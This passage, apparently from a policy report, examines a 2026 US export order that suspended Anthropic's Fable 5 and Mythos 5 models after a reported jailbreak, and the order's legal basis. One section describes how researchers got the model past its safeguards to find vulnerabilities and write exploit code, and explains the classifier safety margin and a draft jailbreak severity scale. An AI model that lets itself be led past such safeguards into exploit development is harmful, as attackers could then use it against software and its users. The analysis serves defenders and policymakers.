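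Concern about China may also have contributed to the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could have used the model for attacks or tried to copy its abilities through distillation. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Only one anonymous source supports this explanation, and neither Lutnick's letter nor Sacks' post, as reported, gave it as the reason.

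### What stayed on

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker substitute. The order concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some Glasswing members did not know at first whether it also covered the older Mythos Preview. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that at least some members could still use it, and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, confirmed that it had access. Some vetted defenders therefore kept Mythos-level cyber abilities while the government was treating the release of newer versions as a security threat. This difference in treatment is easier to defend because Mythos Preview had far fewer users than Fable 5.

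The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned in the week of the order that it could no longer get access. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was judging organisations one by one in light of the export rules, but Anthropic did not publish its criteria.

### Effects on customers, agencies and allies

Customers of several companies lost Fable 5 at the same time. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) lists Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot among the services affected, and describes sessions failing midway. The article is a weak source for technical details, but Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that it still had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

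Users had no date for the model's return. Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington over the weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday those talks had ended with the controls still in place. The four members of Congress noted in their letter on 18 June that the model was still unavailable.

The effect on US agencies is harder to measure. The administration had been discussing giving its main civilian cyberdefence agency full access to Mythos, and Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* predicted that the shutdown would complicate such plans. Agency technology officials were already struggling to get access to Mythos and work out how to use it, so the order delayed plans more than it interrupted established work. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly supported putting national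 security first and said some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's planned share sale.

Allied countries lost access on the same terms as adversaries. Because Anthropic already prohibited use from China, lawful customers in friendly countries bore much of the immediate loss. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons", and criticised Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building its own competitive systems.

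Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut off those who depend on it. The European Commission said the events underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call", though his company competes with Anthropic and could gain customers from such fears.

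The dispute was still going on when Trump and Amodei attended the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The order had already given them a reason to splinter, because no foreign government could prevent it or appeal against it on behalf of its citizens.

### What lawyers advised

Many companies found that their contracts did not cover what had happened. The law firm Spencer Fane said that suppliers typically compensate customers for short outages with service credits, while a long failure may entitle a customer to end the contract. A government suspension of 18 days fell between the two. The firm recommended separate terms for such cases, with prompt notice and lower fees first, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract.

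Spencer Fane also advised companies to revise their force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after events outside its control. Many of these clauses mention government action only in general terms. The firm wanted contracts to specifically mention the sudden loss of a model and state how quickly the supplier must provide a replacement. Such detail matters because a supplier whose product is built on a suspended model may still be able to perform the contract with an older model, at lower quality.

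Disputes can also arise when a model returns. A provider may add stricter safeguards to satisfy the government, and these may block harmless work that a customer paid for. Spencer Fane suggested agreeing in advance who bears the cost and whether such a change amounts to a different service. It also suggested that AI vendors declare any pending or threatened export controls and promise notice of new ones. A vendor can keep that promise only if the government warns it first, and Anthropic had a few hours' warning.

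Contract terms can shift the loss, but they do not keep a tool working. Steptoe therefore advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model, and Spencer Fane expected customers to ask vendors for proof that they could switch to a substitute. The substitute would ideally come from another developer, because customers who fell back on Opus 4.8 in June were relying on the government to leave Anthropic's remaining models alone.

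Greenberg Traurig told clients to consider whether they needed to restrict their staff's use of AI tools by nationality. Steptoe noted that a global law firm might have to decide which tools its lawyers could use by citizenship instead of role. Mayer Brown said that, on a broad reading of the letter, technology companies could need licences both to sell AI services to foreign customers and to let foreign engineers maintain those services. On a narrower reading, the government was concerned only with models that have dangerous offensive abilities, and most companies would have little to change.

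## How serious the reported jailbreak was and what was changed

The order of 12 June was based on a research report that few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read. The main factual question is whether the report revealed a danger that only Fable 5 posed. If an attacker could get the same help from other models on the market, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop such attacks.

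### What Amazon's researchers found

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had asked her for an opinion on the report. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Their work showed that a user could get around a safeguard, but not that Fable 5 could discover unknown flaws, the ability that had made Mythos Preview so alarming in April. Moussouris added that the researchers had done several steps by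 hand.

Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its 12 June statement. It wrote then that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that every jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or minor findings. It mentioned the exploit demonstration in its 30 June post. Such code can help a defender check that a repair works, but it is closer to an attack than a description of the flaw is. An official who had seen Amazon's report had reason to find the 12 June statement incomplete.

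Besides Amazon's report, another researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model reportedly alarmed the administration, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic's published comparison with other models covers only the Amazon report.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could produce the same results, and reported on 30 June that they could.

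| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic gave the first three models as examples, so the others may have found the vulnerabilities too. Haiku 4.5's inclusion is striking because it is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company and its weights are public, so no American order can withdraw it.

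If the comparison is accurate, the jailbreak gave an attacker no added capability in these cases. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models found the vulnerabilities without a bypass, so an attacker would have found it easier to use one of them.

The comparison cannot rule out a wider bypass. Strong and weak models both pass easy tests and differ only on harder ones. Someone who refined the technique might have got Fable 5 to find flaws that Haiku 4.5 would miss, and repeating Amazon's examples would not reveal that. Anthropic also did not report success rates or costs, so the weaker models may have needed more attempts.

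Fable 5's system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, includes results from people who tried to find wider bypasses, according to a summary by SC Media. A public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific and fairly simple task. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced none. Testers at 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, and failed.

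After the model's return, the nonprofit FAR.AI independently tested four models, as described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, and it tested Fable 5 after the repair. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model that resists known techniques may still be vulnerable to a new one.

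### The case for acting anyway

On 12 June the government had a working bypass, and the developer had assured it that the bypass was harmless. New Kerala (2026) reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the order, wrote that neither the trusted partner nor the US government agreed. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" and argued that a jailbreak that let people operate one must be serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes a fear that advanced cyber abilities would reach "people who shouldn’t have them".

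Sacks assumed that the jailbreak gave access to the weapon-like abilities, but Anthropic denied that it did. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, officials would have struggled to rule out such access in an afternoon. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too.

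Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* cites a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". An attacker with comparable help could do a lot of damage, because they could break in before a bank or power company could repair its software.

On 22 June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, not years (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). Olivia Shen, a security specialist at the University of Sydney, told Regan that small and medium-sized businesses would be the most exposed. The warning was about frontier models in general, so it supports the government's urgency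 more than its judgement of this jailbreak. The agencies also urged organisations to use AI tools to find flaws earlier, but the suspension had just removed access to two such tools.

Anthropic also chose and ran the comparison itself while it was losing business, and outsiders cannot check all of its technical claims. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Simula could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. Simula noted that such practices are common in the industry, and its criticism concerned benchmarks, not jailbreaks.

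Still, Anthropic had named GPT-5.5 on 12 June and the model was already on sale, so officials could probably have given it Amazon's examples and checked the comparison long before the 18-day suspension ended.

### The security professionals' letter

Many cybersecurity professionals opposed the order. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media. By Monday about 100 security professionals had signed it, including people from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

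The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could review code in much the same way, and security experts already used other models, including open-source ones, for this work. They assumed that adversaries had frontier models or something almost as powerful, and argued that withdrawing Fable 5 would therefore mainly hurt defenders, who have to follow the rules.

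The letter is good evidence of how working defenders rated Fable 5 against its rivals, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. The signatories also rated Mythos-class models lower than Anthropic did. On 30 June, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The signatories' case depends only on other models being able to produce the results in the report, not on their lower rating of Mythos-class models.

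Moussouris argued that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. Kahn noted, however, that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. Moussouris had dealt with overly broad controls before. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software" whose wording also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She helped negotiate exemptions for defenders, which took years.

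Her review may also have made the dispute worse. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer had not helped. This suggests that officials were unlikely to accept her as a neutral judge, though it does not rebut her technical account.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that other critics feared AI companies would remove abilities that defenders already rely on, to avoid punishment for models that can find vulnerabilities.

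Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who criticized the order, told CyberScoop that limits on exporting frontier models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. AI Frontiers argues that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields and gives the Fable 5 case as an example, although it calls that jailbreak "alleged". This is a good reason to investigate every such report, but it does not show how dangerous this one was.

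### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's judgement that the jailbreak was minor depends on how it sets its safety classifiers. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. If a user tricks a classifier into allowing one of these requests, the answer is likely to be harmless too. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate some users.

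After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. In the table, "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
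| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category if weaker models could find them. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic described everything the jailbreak unlocked as routine defensive work, but its published categories list exploit development as high-risk, and it says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. At least one answer therefore seems to have come from beyond the safety margin, although Anthropic can reply that every model it tested wrote the same demonstration and that defenders need such code to test repairs.

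The margin also protects only against small breaches, because a universal jailbreak would let a user cross it entirely. Anthropic therefore also relies on other safeguards, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but worked with the government on a fix. It trained an improved classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 may still answer in the remaining cases, but Anthropic says its answers would not have enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say how well the classifier handles variations on the technique.

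Requests that the classifier blocks are still sent to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the fix stopped Fable 5 from giving this help but hardly reduced the help available to an attacker. It did more to show that Anthropic could close a reported gap quickly, and it may also have made it harder to attack the stronger model in related ways.

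Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often, but promised to refine the classifier. Moussouris had predicted that no meaningful fix was possible and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's 99% figure is evidence that a meaningful fix was possible, though the extra false alarms support the prediction that it would weaken the model for defence. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power while adversaries keep working.

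Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order. CAISI had relevant experience, because it and the UK's AI Security Institute had found a range of vulnerabilities in earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

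CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment, so the public knows its opinion only through Anthropic, the company whose model it tested. It is unclear what CAISI tested or what reservations it had. Its silence does not mean that it disagrees with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* says that, a few days after Trump's executive order of 2 June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

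### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government agreed during emergency calls that officials had no clear tools for judging how serious a jailbreak was, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian report citing Politico. They then began drafting shared criteria while the export controls were still in force.

Anthropic outlined a proposal on 30 June and published a fuller draft after Fable 5's return, with contributions from its Glasswing partners. The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It has four criteria:

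- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if a jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

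The table applies these rules to Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's account of it, and to an imagined universal jailbreak that needs only one prompt.

| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Hypothetical universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results | Highest score, because it unlocks expert-level help with severe attacks |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because it works for many kinds of attack |
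| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, because it works on the first prompt |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, high once it is public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The first result depends entirely on the comparison with other models. If an official decided that Fable 5 had found the flaws a little faster than its rivals and gave the capability gain a low score instead of zero, the other three criteria would also count. The technique worked on several flaws, and the press had described it by Monday 15 June, which would earn it the full score for discoverability. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the finding up the scale, so it matters a lot who runs the comparison.

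Ratings also change as other models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but today the same answer would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to measure what one jailbreak adds to the existing danger. But a jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though attackers in general have become more dangerous.

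0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and bases 40% of the score on how many developers and models a technique affects. A technique that works on every company's models therefore scores higher, whereas under Anthropic's draft a jailbreak scores lower if the same help is available elsewhere.

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted that it knew little about the details. It also observed that Anthropic was trying to write rules for the whole industry. The company would benefit from a scale on which its own disputed case scores zero. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme on the HackerOne platform where outside researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

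The proposal has since moved to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum has published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework uses nearly the same four criteria as the proposal, scored from zero to three, and also gives capability gain the most weight. A jailbreak gets a three for capability gain if the model performs as if it had no safeguards. The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should still deal with it through their ordinary policies. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

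## The legal basis of the order and the objections to it

To restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed a law that covered the models, the way people used them and the people he wanted to exclude. Even a serious jailbreak would not by itself have given the Commerce Department that power. Lutnick cited two provisions, but several lawyers outside government doubt that either one authorizes all the restrictions in his letter of 12 June. No court has decided the question.

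### How an is-informed letter works

Most American export controls are public. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and an exporter can look up whether a product needs a licence for a given country. An is-informed letter is private and binds only the company that receives it. Its licence requirement takes effect at once, even if the product is not on any list.

Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters concern dealings with particular parties, mainly in China, that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and broader public restrictions often follow. Officials can use a letter to stop a shipment without first writing a rule for a whole industry, but other companies cannot read the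 letter to learn what the government considers dangerous.

Just Security considered the power familiar but called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. A letter about chips might stop one supplier from selling to a few Chinese factories, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, including those living in the United States, and concerned a product that had not previously been under export restrictions.

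### The two provisions

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two grounds in the letter as section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. Congress passed the act in 2018. BIS writes the regulations and added the controls on military intelligence in January 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*.

| | Section 4817(b)(1) | Section 744.22(b) |
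|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Emerging and foundational technology that federal agencies have identified as essential to national security | Any item subject to the export regulations |
| When BIS may act | After that identification | When there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in a listed country |
| Countries | No fixed list, but the Secretary must consider existing country restrictions | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group that includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |
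| Letter to a single company | Allowed as an interim control | Allowed by specific notice |

Either provision would be enough on its own if it supported the whole order. Section 4817 applies to any country, but only to technology that has been through a formal process. Section 744.22 doesn't require that process but covers only particular countries.

### Emerging technology

Section 4817, as printed in the U.S. Code, has two steps. First, the President leads a process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and other agencies identify technologies that need control. The agencies must give the public notice and a chance to comment. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technologies, how controls would affect development in the United States and whether controls would limit their spread. Second, the Commerce Secretary sets controls on those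 technologies, and can do so by publishing regulations or using interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

That last phrase is the government's best textual argument, because it plainly allows a letter to one company. The government can also argue that an interim power would be of little use if officials had to finish a public consultation first, since Fable 5 was in wide use within three days.

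But the power to send a letter applies only to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the interagency process. On the most natural reading, a letter can replace the published regulations, but only after the agencies have identified the technology through that process. The head of BIS later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review. Unless the agencies had identified this kind of model earlier, the first ground has a serious gap.

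The missing process would also have been useful in practice, because it would have required officials to ask whether developers abroad had comparable technology. That was the central factual dispute about the jailbreak, and Anthropic's comparison with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was directly relevant to it.

Section 4817 also requires the Secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Lutnick's letter treated Canada and China alike, although he may have considered the difference and concluded that Anthropic could not reliably tell users apart. Under the same section, the Secretary need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. Fable 5 was arguably such a product, but the clause did not forbid him to impose controls on it.

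### Whether a model is technology

Export law uses the word "technology" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Mayer Brown explains that it means information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, such as a commodity or a piece of software. A blueprint for a missile engine qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to build the engine. Lutnick's letter did not identify any product for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. A model can help with many tasks without being necessary for any of them, since a programmer can often do the same work by hand or with another model.

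The government has a partial precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and gave the weights of some AI models their own classification, 4E091. A government lawyer could argue that if weights are controlled technology, the model that runs on them must be too. However, the rule left open whether a model is technology, and the Trump administration never enforced it. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown concludes that if the June letter treats the models themselves as the controlled item, it is the first time Commerce has controlled a model rather than its weights or source code.

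The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before anyone had a system like Fable 5 in mind.

The government might do better to argue that the model's answers are technology. Working exploit code is information that an attacker needs to build a cyberweapon, and it may be just as dangerous when a machine writes it. This argument would fit Mayer Brown's narrower reading of the letter. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and the letter also covered harmless requests, such as a French student asking for help with an essay.

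These difficulties matter less for section 744.22, which applies to any item subject to the regulations, including software. BIS could avoid the argument about technology by treating Fable 5 as software, but it would still have to show that foreign users received the software.

### Diversion to military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used in, or diverted to, a "military-intelligence end use" in a listed country, or will reach a "military-intelligence end user" from such a country. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines these end users as the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed services. They include Russia's Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU) and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff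 Department. A separate section covers other government intelligence organisations.

The definition of an end use is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing items on American military control lists in support of one of these organisations. Breaking into a foreign bank would not obviously qualify unless the attacker's software counted as a listed military item. But the government does not need to show such an end use, because a risk that the GRU itself would use Fable 5 is enough.

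There is reasonable evidence for some such risk. Mayer Brown, which criticises other parts of the order, writes that the models' reported offensive abilities give BIS's finding a factual basis in the public record. Lutnick also relied on this risk in his 26 June letter letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

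It is harder to justify a worldwide licence requirement on the basis of a risk in listed countries. The regulation lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports", but Lutnick's letter covered every export to every foreign person. The phrase "wherever located" in the regulation describes the military-intelligence organisations, so it allows BIS to stop a sale to a GRU office in Vienna, for example, but does not extend to an Austrian hospital.

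The government can reply that a hosted service with open registration cannot reliably tell where its users come from. A Russian officer could sign up from Vienna with a false name and a local payment card, so a licence rule limited to Russia would not stop him. Because any foreign account might be his, it is sensible to cover unverified users in allied countries. The argument is much weaker for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew, and for the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The officer could also borrow an American's account, which the letter would not have blocked.

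The licensing procedure is also poorly suited to a worldwide rule. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", so the applicant has to overcome an expectation of refusal. The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of a bank in London, it would have had no such information to supply, and the presumption would still have applied. A strict procedure makes sense for exports to Chinese military intelligence, but applying it to everyone made the licence requirement close to a ban. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for named organisations instead of asking Anthropic to obtain licences for them.

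Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could try to combine the two provisions, relying on section 744.22 for the danger and section 4817 for the worldwide reach. It would still need to show that federal agencies had identified the technology.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. When a customer in Paris uses a model hosted in the United States, the weights do not move. Andrew Reddie (2026), director of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, describes this in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* as access to a capability without possession of the technology. Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2026) goes further in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*,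 arguing that there was no "export" to restrict and that the letter was "legally deeply flawed".

BIS had taken a similar position for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that giving customers remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website at the end of June, Mayer Brown reported, and companies across the industry rely on them. In guidance on the sale of computing capacity, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, a foreign engineer who runs a design program on an American server gets the result but not the program.

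The government's best reply is that a frontier model such as Fable 5 may give users expertise that customers of cloud services in 2009 had to supply themselves. If an American engineer emailed a foreign intelligence officer instructions for breaking into a power grid, few people would object to treating that as a transfer of sensitive information. The officer gets much the same result if a model writes the instructions. Reddie reports that policymakers and security officials increasingly think access to advanced AI may itself be a strategically important transfer.

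BIS can also change its position, because advisory opinions are its own interpretations of the law. But an agency would normally explain why it was reversing a position that an industry had relied on, and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. A company reading the opinions on 11 June had no warning that BIS would take the opposite view the next day.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the "mere usage" of a model. Most use involves nothing sensitive, so the risk that the model will give dangerous answers again justifies a narrower restriction than the letter imposed. The government can answer that no one knows in advance which user will find a jailbreak, but that is true of every capable model on the market.

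The theory has an odd result inside the United States. If using a model counts as receiving controlled technology, a Canadian accountant in Chicago receives a deemed export when she asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet, even though neither she nor the model has left the country and she gets back only a corrected spreadsheet. Congress and BIS developed the deemed-export rule for cases such as a foreign engineer who studies restricted designs in an American laboratory and can take that knowledge home.

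### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill on this question, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to export-controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology vendor Introl. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

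Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power, since Congress would have little reason to grant an authority that BIS already had. The government can answer that lawmakers often write bills to confirm or clarify an existing power, and that a bill passed by one chamber cannot change the meaning of a 2018 law. This is a good answer about the House's actions, but BIS's own request for the power is better evidence that it lacked it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority.

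### The November rule on chips

BIS then released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced AI chips on 15 November, without waiting for the bill. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote use closer to those on physical shipments, so that nobody can avoid the restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. The announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as evidence that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

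The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already provides that much has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also applies when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

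BIS also claims that part of this ban dates from a rule of October 2023, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS now says that this rule already covered chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre that rented computing power to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, this is likely to surprise many companies, because BIS did not say so expressly in 2023 and many of them thought that such rentals were lawful.

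The November rule makes it harder to argue that BIS considers remote use outside its powers, but it does not settle the dispute about Fable 5. Under the new rule, BIS controls chips that a supplier physically ships, and the remote customer matters because of what happens to the chips afterwards. Nothing comparable left the United States when a foreign customer used a model on an American server. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of even the chip rule, because some of it appears to regulate a service. The new rule is also narrower than Lutnick's letter, because its remote-access provisions apply only to customers linked to particular countries.

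In the same rule, BIS formally removed the 4E091 classification for model weights. It also removed a related provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government gave up the published classification closest to a control on frontier models five months after it had used a private letter to control two of them. It can still send more letters, because the rule includes a new is-informed provision for chips.

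### Kessler's testimony and the questions from Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave the fullest official defence of the procedure in July, at a budget hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to issue an is-informed letter.

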